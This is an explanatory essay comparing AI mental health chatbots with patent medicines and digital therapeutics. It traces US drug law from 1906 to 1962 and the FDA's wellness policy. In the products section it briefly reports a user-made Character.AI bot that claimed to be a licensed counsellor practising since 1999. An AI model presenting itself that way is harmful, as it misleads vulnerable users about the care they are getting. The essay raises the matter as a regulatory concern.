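# What regulating patent medicines and digital therapeutics teaches about AI mental health chatbots

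## What are AI mental health chatbots, and why compare them with older remedies?

An AI mental health chatbot is a computer program that talks with people, mostly in writing, about their moods, worries or psychiatric symptoms. Some companies build chatbots only for this purpose, but many people have the same conversations with chatbots built for other uses, from office work to role-play. In the United States, health regulators have reviewed very few of these products for safety or benefit. Two earlier kinds of product posed a similar problem. Patent medicines, the branded cure-alls of the nineteenth century, were sold on unproven claims until laws gradually restricted them. Digital therapeutics, a recent class of treatment software, went through regulatory review.

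### The products

A wellness chatbot is one that a company sells for stress, mood or emotional support while stating that it does not treat any disorder. Examples include Ash, from the start-up Slingshot AI, and Wysa. Wysa has more than 6 million users in 105 countries and accepts them from the age of 13, according to *AI Mental Health Apps*, a 2026 assessment by Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews technology for families. In *Is This Chatbot Safe and Evidence-Based?*, Parks, Travers and colleagues (2025) place Wysa in a middle group of "general mental health support" bots, which give advice without claiming to provide treatment and so stay outside medical-device rules. The researchers work for Unmind, which sells such a bot. Makers in this group have few obligations to their users. Two similar apps, Earkick and Youper, disappeared from app stores in April 2026 without notice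 or explanation, and Common Sense Media puts their combined users at more than 3 million.

Companion chatbots act as a friend, partner or fictional character over weeks or months. On Character.AI, the best-known service, users create the characters, and many have created therapists. *Digital Mental Health Tools and AI Therapy Chatbots* (Palmer and Schwan, 2025) reports that by January 2024 the site had 475 bots with "therapist", "psychiatrist" or "psychologist" in their descriptions. One of them, named "Psychologist", had received more than 18 million messages. Parks and colleagues found another that claimed to be a licensed counsellor in practice since 1999, with a small notice below telling users to treat everything it said as fiction.

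General-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT will attempt almost any task in words, and people use them for emotional support. Rejoyn, a prescription smartphone app from the drug company Otsuka, is at the other end of the range. It is hardly a chatbot, because it delivers a fixed six-week course of exercises and short lessons. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, cleared this digital therapeutic in 2024 for adults with major depression who already take an antidepressant.

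The chatbots also differ in their technology. In a scripted chatbot, people write the replies in advance, along with rules for choosing among them, so a user who types that she cannot sleep gets an answer written for that case. Woebot, which launched in 2017, worked largely this way. A large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT and Ash, composes a new reply to each message using patterns learned from large amounts of text, and the company steers it with standing written instructions. Parks and colleagues describe this as gaining flexibility in exchange for less predictable behaviour, which makes the product harder to check. A reviewer can read every line a scripted chatbot can produce but can only sample a language model's conversations, and an update to the model may put that sample out of date. In 2026 the FDA cleared its first patient-facing product containing a language model,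 but the law firm Steptoe attributes the clearance to a design that kept the model away from the decisions.

### How many people use them, and why

Survey estimates vary widely, mostly because the questions differ. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026, and one in ten reported using chatbots for emotional support, which would be around 27 million people. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support from chatbots* (2026) reports 20% for adults under 30, 13% for those aged 30 to 49, and 2% for those over 65. Days later, the health-policy organisation KFF (2026) polled 1,343 adults and found that 16% had used chatbots for any mental health information or advice in the past year, including looking up symptoms and comparing treatments. Only 9% of adults had talked through personal concerns with a chatbot as they might with a companion,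 which is close to Pew's figure for emotional support.

The higher figures need more care. Gawel's (2026) *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* reports a study that counted only adults who already use generative AI. Nearly a third of them had turned to AI for mental health support, as had almost half of those in severe psychological distress. OPEN MINDS's *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* summarises a December 2025 survey for George Mason University that produced a figure of 53.6%. The survey had 507 participants and its question was broad enough to include everyday stress, so it is a weak basis for a national estimate.

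The main American source on young people is a survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21, described in RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026). KPRC Click2Houston's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults have sought mental health advice* (2026) reports that 19.2%, or about 8.2 million people, had sought mental health advice from a chatbot, and that nearly two-thirds of them had told no one. An English survey found a much lower share, nearly 3% of adolescents, with markedly higher use among marginalised and vulnerable groups, according to Sandle's *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (2026). Differences in age range and wording may explain part of the gap, though probably not all of it.

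Among people who had used AI for physical or mental health advice, the most common reason was speed, with 65% telling KFF that wanting a quick answer was a major reason. Another 36% felt more comfortable looking things up in private. About one in five could not afford a provider, and nearly as many had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Among users under 30, 38% had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Insurance status shows the same pressure, as 30% of uninsured adults had asked AI for mental health advice, compared with 14% of insured adults. In a Gallup poll reported by PBS, roughly two in ten users gave as a reason that a provider had ignored or dismissed them in the past, or that they were too embarrassed to talk to a person.

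A shortage of clinicians helps explain these answers. Palmer and Schwan cite estimates that US providers meet only 26.4% of the population's need for mental health care, that about half of US counties have no provider at all, and that 45% of psychiatrists do not accept insurance. Smithsonian Magazine gave an older count of 158 million Americans living in areas short of mental health workers. One patient told Parks and colleagues that the alternative to a chatbot was no care at all. The lack of other care is the strongest argument against heavy regulation, but it depends on the chatbot being better than nothing. In the KFF poll, only 42% of those who had consulted AI about their mental health went on to see a professional.

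KFF found that 85% of users were at least somewhat satisfied with chatbots' answers on mental health, though only 27% were very satisfied. The wider public is more doubtful. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) analyses a June 2026 Pew survey in which 36% of adults thought that chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for depression, 17% thought the opposite, and a third were unsure. Neither poll can show whether the products work. Someone who feels better after a month of talking to a chatbot can't know how that month would have gone without it, and buyers of bottled remedies were in the same position.

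### The comparison with older remedies

A patent medicine was a branded remedy that its maker sold directly to the public, usually with a secret formula and a promise to cure a long list of complaints. The name comes from the letters patent that the English crown granted to some early makers. Most American products were trademarked but not patented, because a patent would have required publishing the recipe.

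A digital therapeutic is software that treats a named condition and has clinical evidence behind it. Lavagnino (2025), in *AI in Mind*, uses the term more loosely for any software-based treatment delivered through a phone, tablet or computer, and cites a figure of 90.2 million users in 2022, far too many for the few products that regulators have authorised. In the strict sense, a regulator has also reviewed the maker's evidence and allowed it to sell the software as a treatment. Mattioli (2021), in *Second Thoughts on FDA's Covid-Era Mental Health App Policy*, dates the first such permission in the United States to 2017. By then, developers were already selling "wellness" apps based on cognitive behavioural therapy, in which patients learn to notice and challenge distorted thoughts. The same exercise can therefore appear in a wellness app or a digital therapeutic. The two differ in what the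 maker claims and in the proof that comes with that claim.

Several writers have compared mental health technology to the unregulated remedies of the past. STAT's *We need a way to tell useful mental health tech from digital snake oil*, an opinion article in a health-news outlet, begins with America before drug regulation, when infants' "soothing syrups" contained morphine and marketing drove the sale of tonics. According to a summary in Patient Worthy's *How Can We Tell What Mental Health Tech is Actually Effective?* (2023), the article went on to argue that the field needed one common standard, because several groups had published standards for digital mental health products but nobody had turned them into rules or a review process. A new federal agency would take years to set up and would review products slowly, so the article preferred an industry body with an oversight board, which could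 build on the checks that investors and others already make on start-ups. That is an odd conclusion to draw from a history in which Congress had to step in. Patient Worthy also credits the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 with setting standards for safe and effective medicines, but the Act dealt mainly with contents and labels, and Congress did not require proof that a drug works until 1962.

The Psychotherapy Action Network (PsiAN) calls part of the market "digital snake oil". It compares the response to the therapist shortage with meeting a shortage of antibiotics by supplying diluted or untested ones. PsiAN advocates for psychotherapy, and psychotherapists compete with these products. The Guardian reported a similar warning from researchers, who compared some developers of health apps to "snake oil salesmen of the 1860s".

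Comparing chatbots with patent medicines assumes only that nobody had checked whether the medicines worked or were safe, not that they were worthless, as the insult "snake oil" implies. A syrup containing morphine did quiet crying babies, but the morphine also made it dangerous. The parallel fits some chatbots better than others. Patent medicine makers advertised cures, and a company that sells a wellness chatbot at least advertises relief. ChatGPT, however, became a source of emotional support largely because people chose to use it that way, so there are fewer claims for a rule to regulate.

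The comparison is about who must prove what when a company sells a health product, and whether the proof must come before or after the sale. In 1900, the maker of a tonic had to prove nothing before selling it. Otsuka had to satisfy the FDA before it could market Rejoyn. The maker of a wellness chatbot can start selling immediately, and officials, researchers or injured users have to show later that something is wrong.

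### Who can demand proof

In the United States, several bodies share that work. The FDA can require evidence before sale, but only for products that meet the legal definition of a drug or medical device. Software meets that definition when its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease, and the maker is responsible for complying, according to the Petrie-Flom Center at Harvard Law School. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive advertising and unfair business practices in nearly every industry, generally after a product is on the market. It can also order companies to hand over information. In September 2025 it opened an inquiry into seven chatbot companies, which Fortune (2025) reported was asking how they measure and monitor harm to children and teenagers.

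State licensing boards decide who may practise medicine, psychology or counselling, and discipline those who practise badly. Because their powers concern people, it is unclear how far they can regulate software. Pennsylvania's medical board is testing this with a case against Character.AI under the state's medical practice act. The Petrie-Flom Center knows of no earlier case in which a medical board used such a law against a chatbot. State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, can sue companies under consumer-protection law. Like the boards, they usually act after something has gone wrong.

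### What counts as proof

People usually start treatment for depression when they feel bad, and many would improve somewhat without it. A before-and-after comparison can't separate that improvement from any effect of the product. In KFF Health News' *In a Murky Sea of Mental Health Apps, Consumers Left Adrift*, John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, said people assume that a mental health app is better than nothing, and asked, "But what if it isn't better than nothing?"

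A randomised trial is the standard way to test whether a product works. Researchers randomly assign participants to the product or to a comparison group, called the control. This makes the groups alike on average, in both known and unknown respects, so if their results differ by more than luck would plausibly explain, the product is probably the cause.

The result then depends heavily on what the control group gets. People in a waitlist control get nothing during the trial and receive the treatment afterwards. This is inexpensive and seems fair, but everyone knows who is waiting, and the app's users benefit from attention, routine and hope as well as from anything the app itself does. A sham control is a product that looks like the treatment and takes similar time but lacks the part that researchers believe is effective. Suppose, with invented figures, that scores on a depression questionnaire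 fall from 15 to 10 among app users, from 15 to 13 among people on a waitlist, and from 15 to 11 among sham users. The app's users improve by three points more than the waitlist group but only one point more than the sham group. A company could truthfully advertise the first result, although most of that advantage would have come from having any plausible app. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records that the outside advisers the agency convened in November 2025 to discuss AI therapy devices felt that waitlist controls "may not be ideal". However, a good sham for a chatbot is hard to design because friendly conversation may be part of what helps.

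A trial's primary endpoint is the one result that researchers name in advance as its main test, such as the change in a depression score after six weeks. Without it, a company could measure twenty things and publish only the one that came out well. Even if the product did nothing, on average one in twenty independent tests would pass the usual statistical threshold by chance.

Ipsit Vahia, a psychiatrist at McLean Hospital, told KFF Health News that such trials can take years, much longer than the technology takes to change. A company that tests one version of a language model may be selling another by the time it has the results.

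## How did patent medicines come under control?

Congress brought patent medicines under control in stages, mainly through laws passed in 1906, 1912, 1938 and 1962. Sellers found ways around each of the early laws, and Congress usually passed the next one only after a lost court case or a mass poisoning.

### The trade before 1906

Troesken (2010), in *The Elasticity of Demand With Respect to Product Failures*, estimates that Americans spent 39 cents per person on patent medicines in 1810 and $12.69 in 1889, both in 2009 dollars. According to *Patent Medicine and Addiction in America*, druggists, grocers, mail-order houses, travelling peddlers and some doctors all sold remedies containing alcohol, opiates or cocaine. *Secret Remedies and Branded Products*, a 1908 article in the British journal *The Hospital*, gives an estimate of more than 30,000 products on the American market and sales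 of 120 million packages a year.

Most of the medicines contained alcohol, sugar and some vegetable matter, so keeping the formula secret protected the price as well as the recipe. *The Hospital* described an American powder for catarrh (a blocked or running nose) that probably cost a dollar a box in the shops. A chemist who examined it for a state government found only washing soda, worth two or three cents a pound.

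Instead of evidence, makers printed letters from grateful customers, which Troesken describes as largely fictitious, and invoked the authority of doctors. One "Dr. Buckland" advertised a cure for the morphine habit that he claimed to be infallible, though it contained morphine. Someone later found the portrait he used as his own in a biographical dictionary, which identified it as the German composer Ludwig Spohr. Other endorsements came from real people who knew no more about the medicines than the customers did. One advertisement for Peruna, a best-selling catarrh remedy, carried endorsements from fifty members of Congress.

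Newspapers had a financial reason not to question patent medicines. *Patent Medicines* (1906), an earlier article in *The Hospital*, put American spending on these products at £20 million a year and calculated that £8 million of it went to newspapers for advertising. Some advertising contracts also contained a "red clause", under which the maker would withdraw its advertisements if the paper supported laws against the trade.

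Troesken tries to explain why patent medicines kept their customers even though they cured nobody. In his model, a patient's belief that the next medicine will work equals 1/(k + f), where k is the patient's medical knowledge, with 1 meaning complete ignorance, and f is the number of failures the patient has seen. The most the patient will pay is that belief multiplied by the value of a cure. An ignorant patient who values a cure at $500 will pay up to $250 after one failure, $167 after two and $125 after three. After 3,000 failures the patient will still pay about 17 cents, so a maker who can produce a bottle for less still has a buyer.

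Troesken chose a formula that never reaches zero, arguing that people at the time could not use medical knowledge to rule out a remedy and had to try it. The basic version also leaves out patients who recover on their own. Including them would probably help the sellers, since a customer whose cough cleared up would tend to credit the medicine. Makers encouraged the same mistake by adding laxatives or stimulants, whose effects customers could feel, and by selling old mixtures under new names.

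The morphine syrups for infants had stronger effects. Smithsonian magazine's *How Advertising Shaped the First Opioid Epidemic* reproduces an 1885 advertisement for one of them, the teething remedy Mrs. Winslow's Soothing Syrup, showing a mother with two contented children. Parents generally did not know the syrup contained morphine, because the maker did not have to disclose it.

In 1905 the journalist Samuel Hopkins Adams began "The Great American Fraud", a series of eleven articles in *Collier's* magazine that compared what the advertisements promised with what the bottles contained. Adams attacked the heavily alcoholic tonics and the opiates in infants' syrups, and exposed the red clauses in advertising contracts that had kept many newspapers quiet.

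### Honest labels: the 1906 Act

By then, members of Congress had introduced nearly 100 food and drug bills since 1879, according to FDA's *The 1906 Food and Drugs Act and Its Enforcement*. Harvey Wiley, chief chemist at the Department of Agriculture, had won publicity by feeding preservatives to young volunteers, whom newspapers called the Poison Squad. The final push for a federal law came from Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, which disgusted readers with its account of the meat-packing industry. The law therefore owed at least as much to anger about food as to anger about medicines. *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (Law and Libecap, 2004) adds that some producers wanted regulation because it would put their competitors at a disadvantage.

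The Pure Food and Drug Act, which President Theodore Roosevelt signed on 30 June 1906, banned adulterated and misbranded drugs from interstate trade. A label could not be "false or misleading in any particular", and it had to state the amount of any of eleven dangerous ingredients, including alcohol, opium, morphine, heroin and cocaine. Wiley's Bureau of Chemistry, the forerunner of the FDA, examined products already on the market, and the government could then seize the goods or prosecute the seller. Makers did not need permission before selling a drug, and they could still put morphine in a baby's syrup as long as the label stated the amount.

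Some makers withdrew a product rather than describe it, as the firm behind the washing-soda powder did. Others changed their formulas but kept the old claims. Some cited the law in their advertising. *A Brief History of Drug Advertising and Regulation*, from the American Institute of the History of Pharmacy, includes an advertisement for Dr. J. O. Lambert's Syrup of Pine Tar, "guaranteed under the Pure Food and Drugs Act". The law protected shopkeepers from prosecution for selling illegal goods if the maker had vouched for them. The phrase referred to this guarantee from the maker, and no official had endorsed the syrup.

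There is little good evidence of how the labels affected sales. One estimate, traced to the drug-policy historian David Musto, is that sales of patent medicines containing opiates fell by about a third after makers had to declare the opiates. But a press campaign was frightening the same customers at the same time, so the estimate doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. A later survey, *Habit-Forming Drugs in Proprietary Medicines* (1916), covered 1,108 products and relied on their labels for the ingredients. None listed cocaine, while 28 external remedies and 42 mixtures for coughs, diarrhoea and similar complaints listed opiates. Only four preparations were soothing syrups or powders for children. Without a matching count from before 1906, the survey can't show how much had changed.

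Brecher (1972), in *The Consumers Union Report on Licit and Illicit Drugs*, credits the labels and the public campaign with helping to prevent new cases of addiction. However, the modest decline in addiction he describes started from a peak in the 1890s, so the Act can't have begun it. The National Library of Medicine considers the label rule inadequate for the soothing syrups, which remained legal until the Harrison Act of 1914, a federal narcotics law.

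Disclosure changed the contents of some bottles, but it did not shrink the trade. In *Patent Medicine*, Golar (1913), a chemist for the state of Texas, predicted that the industry would be dying, though "dying hard", around 1920. By Troesken's figures, Americans spent $26.07 per person on patent medicines in 1919, about twice as much as in 1889.

### False cures and the Supreme Court

The ban on false labels seemed to cover false promises of a cure, and officials at first enforced it that way. By 1911 the Department of Agriculture had records of nearly thirty cases in which a seller had pleaded guilty or had not contested a seizure. The products included Gowan's Pneumonia Cure and Sure Thing Tonic. Sellers had little reason to fight, because a prosecution usually ended in confiscation and a small fine, according to *History of Federal Regulation*, a page by critics of the FDA.

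Dr. Johnson, who sold a "Mild Combination Treatment for Cancer", did contest the charges. The treatment was a set of products with names such as Cancerine, and the labels carried the same guarantee as Lambert's syrup. Prosecutors alleged that the products were worthless and that Johnson knew it. In *United States v. Johnson* (1911), the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that Johnson had not broken the 1906 Act, even if both allegations were true.

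Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the majority, took "misbranded" to mean a false statement about what a product was, possibly including its strength and purity. The specific offences in the Act, such as imitating another product or failing to declare alcohol, all concerned identity. The Act also applied to sellers who made honest errors. Holmes thought this was reasonable for errors about the contents of a bottle, but that Congress was unlikely to have meant to treat "mistaken praise" the same way. Congress had also assigned the judging of labels to a bureau of chemists, who could analyse a tablet but were poorly placed to judge its effect on cancer. Holmes doubted that Congress had meant to set standards in subjects "where opinions are far apart".

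In his dissent, Justice Charles Evans Hughes pointed out that the Senate had passed a version of the law that covered only statements about ingredients, and that later amendments widened it to any statement about the article itself. He accepted that doctors disagreed about many remedies, but argued that if everyone agreed a tablet was worthless, selling it as a cancer cure was a lie about a fact. Even under his reading, a court would have had to acquit whenever a claim was a matter of opinion, so the law would have reached only the most blatant frauds.

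The ruling came days after the maker of Lindley's Epilepsy Remedy pleaded guilty to violating the same Act. Manufacturers who had started to tone down their labels could now restore their claims of cures, and some did.

### Fraud law and its limits

Congress responded in 1912 with the Sherley Amendment, which extended misbranding to cover "false and fraudulent" claims about curative effect. Prosecutors had to prove both that the medicine did not do what the label promised and that the seller had meant to deceive. The government could again prosecute cases like Johnson's, where it alleged deliberate fraud, but not honest medical disagreement. The makers of Eckman's Alterative, a supposed cure for tuberculosis, challenged the amendment and lost in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Seven Cases of Eckman's Alterative v. United States* (1915), in which Hughes wrote the opinion.

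Prosecutors also charged sellers over a product's contents where they could, because those charges required no proof of intent. *United States v. American Laboratories* (1915), a case in the federal district court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania over a remedy called Bad-Em Salz, had three counts about the composition of the salts and one about fraudulent claims about what they could cure.

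If a medicine's label made no false claims about its ingredients, prosecutors had to prove that the seller intended to deceive, and a seller who sincerely believed in the product could defeat the charge. Banbar, a diabetes treatment, remained on sale after the discovery of insulin in the 1920s. The FDA regarded it as inert, so a patient who took it in place of insulin could die. When the agency seized Banbar, the maker went to court and won. FDA's *100 Years Insulin* explains that he persuaded the jury that he believed in the product, which meant that the label was not fraudulent even if it was false.

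The agency lost several cases of this kind. The Sherley Amendment still helped somewhat, and seizures of misbranded and adulterated drugs rose during the 1920s and 1930s. However, the law covered only packages and labels, so a maker could print a modest label and promise a cure in newspaper advertisements.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide

By the 1930s, people widely agreed that the 1906 Act was out of date, but a replacement had stalled in Congress. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes the disaster that prompted Congress to act.

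Sulfanilamide was effective against streptococcal infections, and doctors had used it safely as a tablet and a powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid. Harold Watkins, the company's chief chemist, found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and smell, but not for toxicity, and the law did not require it to. Diethylene glycol is a poison, normally used as antifreeze, and medical journals had already linked it to kidney damage. It made up 72% of the new product, according to Akst's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. Massengill added raspberry flavouring and sent out 633 shipments.

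The elixir killed more than 100 people in 15 states (105 by Akst's count, 71 of them adults). Many were children with sore throats. There was no antidote, and they were in severe pain for one to three weeks before they died of kidney failure.

Massengill's first telegrams asked for the product back without saying that it was lethal, so the FDA made the company send stronger ones. Nearly all of the agency's 239 inspectors and chemists then searched for the bottles. They worked through thousands of order slips and tracked down 200 salesmen, one of whom talked only after Texas authorities jailed him. In South Carolina, an inspector found a partly used bottle on the grave of a man whose doctor had denied any deaths. The searchers recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons Massengill had made. Akst reports that they may have saved as many as 4,000 lives.

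The FDA could act only because of the product's name. An elixir was supposed to contain alcohol, and this one contained none, so the FDA made 25 seizures for misbranding. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no authority to seize it. Walter Campbell, the FDA commissioner, complained of having to rely on a "technical and trivial charge". The company's owner, Samuel Massengill, accepted no responsibility and said that the firm had been supplying a legitimate professional demand, and he was largely right under the law.

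### Safety before sale, and control of advertising

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 closed the gap that Massengill had exposed. Makers now had to provide scientific proof that a new drug was safe before selling it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Pure Food and Drugs*. An application took effect automatically if the FDA raised no objection within a fixed period, so the agency did not have to approve a drug before it was sold.

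The Act also removed the need to prove fraud when a label made a false claim, so the seller's sincere belief in Banbar would no longer have been a defense. It extended the FDA's authority to therapeutic devices, a category that would later include treatment software. Officials gained the power to inspect factories and to ask courts for injunctions, according to *Chronology of Drug Regulation in the United States*. That August, the FDA ruled that patients could take sulfanilamide and certain other dangerous drugs only under expert direction, which began the prescription-only category.

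The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) became responsible for policing advertising. It had already acted against some diabetes remedies, but in 1931 the Supreme Court blocked its order against a maker of obesity tablets because the commission had not shown that the advertising harmed the maker's competitors. The Wheeler-Lea Act of 1938 let the commission act when an advertisement deceived customers, whether or not it hurt another business. The FTC still has this power, which is the basis for the evidence it now expects from advertisers.

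A safe drug that did nothing could still pass the FDA's review. Officials could challenge the claims on its label afterwards, but the burden was on them to show that those claims were false.

### Proof that a drug works

The law that reversed this burden began as an attempt to lower drug prices. Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee wanted more competition and more government control in the drug industry, but his bill had too little support in the Senate. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, describes how the thalidomide disaster led to renewed support for the bill. Thalidomide was a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mainly in Europe, after their mothers took it during pregnancy. In October 1962 Congress passed a heavily revised bill that kept the sections on safety and efficacy and dropped most of those on price.

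Thalidomide had never gone on general sale in the United States, because an FDA reviewer was not satisfied with the evidence of its safety and held up the application. Ballentine credits this to the 1938 Act. Congress was therefore tightening a law that had just worked. Its main addition was a requirement to prove efficacy, which would not by itself have stopped thalidomide, since the drug was quite effective as a sedative.

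Under the 1962 amendments, a maker had to show by "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that a drug did what its label claimed. In practice, this meant trials with a control group. *Need for NAMs*, a paper on failures in drug development, notes that the maker also needed the FDA's explicit approval before it could sell the drug. Previously, a maker could sell a drug if the FDA did not object.

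The amendments also applied to drugs that the FDA had already passed for safety alone. The agency contracted with the National Academy of Sciences and its research arm, the National Research Council, to review them, and the final report was the Council's *Drug Efficacy Study* (1969). The review covered more than 3,400 drugs, all from between 1938 and 1962, according to the FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*. The FDA examined each report from the review and published its findings, and a company that faced losing its approval could ask for a hearing. If a drug failed, its unapproved copies also had to leave the market, and such copies outnumbered the reviewed drugs.

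As of 1984, the review had found 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051 not effective, with 167 still pending, according to Knowledge (XXG), an online copy of Wikipedia. About three in ten had failed, though doctors had been prescribing these drugs for years. The FDA classed a drug as "not effective" if it lacked substantial evidence for at least one use on its label, so some of those drugs may have worked for another use, or may have worked even though no one had run a good trial.

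The review is not quite finished. In May 2026 the FDA issued a final decision on tablets that combine oestrogens with androgens, in a case first docketed in 1976. A few other cases remain open, including one on amphetamines, and the agency lets companies keep selling the drugs in the meantime. Removing a product that already has customers and prescribers takes much longer than keeping it out would have.

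Scholars disagree about whether the 1962 law improved the drugs that came after it. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) cites a 1973 study by the economist Sam Peltzman, who found little evidence that the share of ineffective drugs reaching the market had fallen. Peltzman concluded that the market had already been punishing the sellers of useless drugs. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with a failure rate of three in ten, or with Troesken's history of customers who kept buying remedies that failed. The critics have a stronger argument about cost. Meeting the FDA's requirements costs about as much for a rare disease as for a common one, so the burden is greatest for drugs with few potential buyers. The idea of "orphan" drugs, which no company finds worth developing, emerged in the years after 1962.

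### Britain's slower route

Britain had many of the same products and took longer to control them. *The Hospital* estimated in 1908 that probably more than a third of the secret remedies on sale there were American, and that a firm which had withdrawn or changed a product at home could still ship the old version to Britain. In 1909 the British Medical Association published *Secret Remedies*, a book of chemical analyses that listed each medicine's ingredients and their cost. A box of Beecham's Pills, advertised as "worth a guinea a box", contained about half a farthing's worth of aloes, ginger and soap. The government had a stake in the trade, which brought in an estimated £331,000 a year in revenue. A parliamentary committee recommended controls in August 1914, just as the First World War began, and the government shelved the report. Parliament banned the advertising of cancer cures to the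 public in 1939 and made sellers disclose ingredients in 1941, 35 years after the American rule. Britain did not require a licence based on safety, quality and efficacy until the Medicines Act of 1968, a response to thalidomide.

### What each kind of rule could catch

Disclosure, fraud law, safety review and efficacy review each detect a different fault, so a product can pass three of them and fail the fourth. If Banbar was inert, it had no morphine or alcohol to declare. Its maker was sincere enough to defeat a fraud charge. It might well have passed a safety review, since the danger was that patients would take it instead of insulin. Only a trial of its effect on diabetes would have kept it off the market.

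For Elixir Sulfanilamide, the important test was for safety. The active drug worked, so evidence of efficacy would have reassured people without exposing the danger, while a few simple animal experiments would have revealed the poison. Mrs. Winslow's syrup could probably have passed a short trial of whether it calmed babies. Parents needed to know why it worked, and a truthful label was enough to tell them if they read it.

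Several historians have warned against telling this as a simple story in which the law defeated the quacks. The Smithsonian article quotes David Herzberg and David Courtwright, historians of drugs who blame physicians for most of the opiate addiction of the period. Herzberg even says that patent medicines, with their small doses, caused none. That is hard to reconcile with the National Library of Medicine's account of babies addicted to soothing syrups, but the claim about physicians is well supported. Courtwright adds that a spoonful of an opium remedy probably did stop diarrhoea. Massengill was a reputable firm, not a quack, and sold a real drug largely through doctors. The law that followed its mistake did more to restrain patent medicines than the two that Congress had aimed at them.

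Progress was also uneven and did not go quite as the reformers had planned. Spending on patent medicines reached $44.89 per person in 1939, after three decades of federal regulation. Law and Libecap found that the groups behind the 1906 Act did not gain from it as they had expected, because they could not control the agency or the courts that enforced it. Ballentine's account suggests that chance mattered too, since a bill was already waiting in Congress before each of the two drug disasters. The requirement to prove efficacy never covered everything people take for their health, and dietary supplements are still sold without such proof.

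## How do wellness chatbots stay outside medical-device law?

A company can sell a wellness chatbot without showing a regulator that it works, much as it can a dietary supplement, as long as the company is careful about what it claims. According to the FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), most mental health apps on the market are consumer wellness products that the agency has not reviewed. By then it had authorised fewer than twenty digital devices for mental health, none of which used AI. A chatbot can avoid review if it does not meet the legal definition of a device, or if it does but the FDA has chosen not to regulate it.

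### The legal definition

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device as an instrument, machine, implant or "similar or related article" whose maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease or other condition. The definition also covers articles intended to affect the structure or any function of the body by some means other than chemical action, which is how drugs usually work. The FDA applies the definition to each software function separately, so one app can have some functions that are devices and others that are not.

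Whether a chatbot counts as a medical device therefore depends on its intended use. The maker of Banbar escaped a fraud charge by persuading a jury that he believed in his product, but sincere belief does not determine intended use. The test is the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling. Under the current regulation, eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), the FDA can infer that intent from a company's statements, the product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. The agency can also consider whether the company knows that people use the product for a purpose the company has never advertised. When the FDA revised the rule in 2021, its list of possible evidence included "well-known uses and abuses", "consumer intent" and internal company documents, according to Sidley Austin's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use Could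 Affect Consumer* (2021).

Congress narrowed the definition of a medical device in December 2016 through the 21st Century Cures Act. The Act excludes software functions that a maker intends "for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle", provided they are also "unrelated to" diagnosing, preventing, easing or treating any illness. A meditation timer meets both requirements. A chatbot that teaches people to challenge distorted thoughts is a harder case, because therapists use the same exercise to treat depression. The exclusion does not settle whether a treatment technique becomes "unrelated" to treatment when a company offers it to people who are only stressed. In practice, companies rely on the FDA's guidance.

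### The general wellness policy

The FDA first issued its general wellness policy in 2016 and published the current version, *General Wellness* (2026), on 6 January 2026. Under the policy, the agency does not intend to examine low-risk general wellness products to decide whether they are devices or whether they comply with device rules. The policy goes further than the Cures Act because it also covers products that may legally be devices. However, it is not binding, and the FDA could change it without Congress.

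A company can claim that its product helps with relaxation, stress, sleep, self-esteem or mental acuity, as long as it does not mention a disease. For example, it cannot claim that the product helps treat an anxiety disorder or an eating disorder.

A wellness chatbot can mention a disease and stay outside medical-device law if the claim is about healthy habits. One of the FDA's examples is software that records a user's sleep, work and exercise, which, as part of a healthy lifestyle, "may help living well with anxiety". Another example is software that teaches breathing and relaxation to people living with migraine. The company must use similarly cautious wording, and the link between the habit and the disease must be generally accepted, for example in peer-reviewed publications.

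The 2026 revision made this part of the policy harder to follow. It added a list of features that disqualify a product, including any reference to "specific diseases" in the labelling, advertising or user interface. Read literally, that would rule out the FDA's own anxiety example. The list comes after a passage on wearable sensors, so the agency may have meant it only for them, but *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, a summary by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, applies it to wellness products generally. A cautious company would probably avoid the word "anxiety".

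The product must also be low risk, which means that it is not invasive or implanted and does not use an intervention or technology that could endanger people "if specific regulatory controls are not applied". The FDA's examples of products that fail this test include sunlamps, lasers, electrical stimulation of the nervous system and needles for drawing blood, all of which can injure the body. None of the nine illustrative cases at the end of the guidance is a chatbot, and the three that the agency added in 2026 are all wearables.

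The guidance doesn't limit its low-risk test to physical injury, though. A chatbot that responds badly to a message about suicide could endanger its user, so its risk depends partly on how it behaves in a crisis, which the FDA can't know without examining the product. The agency also advises companies to consider whether it actively regulates products of the same type, and it does regulate computerised behavioural therapy for psychiatric disorders. The guidance would support a critic who argued that a chatbot offering cognitive behavioural exercises belongs to that type and so is not low risk, but it would also support a maker who replied that a product for stressed people is different from a product for patients.

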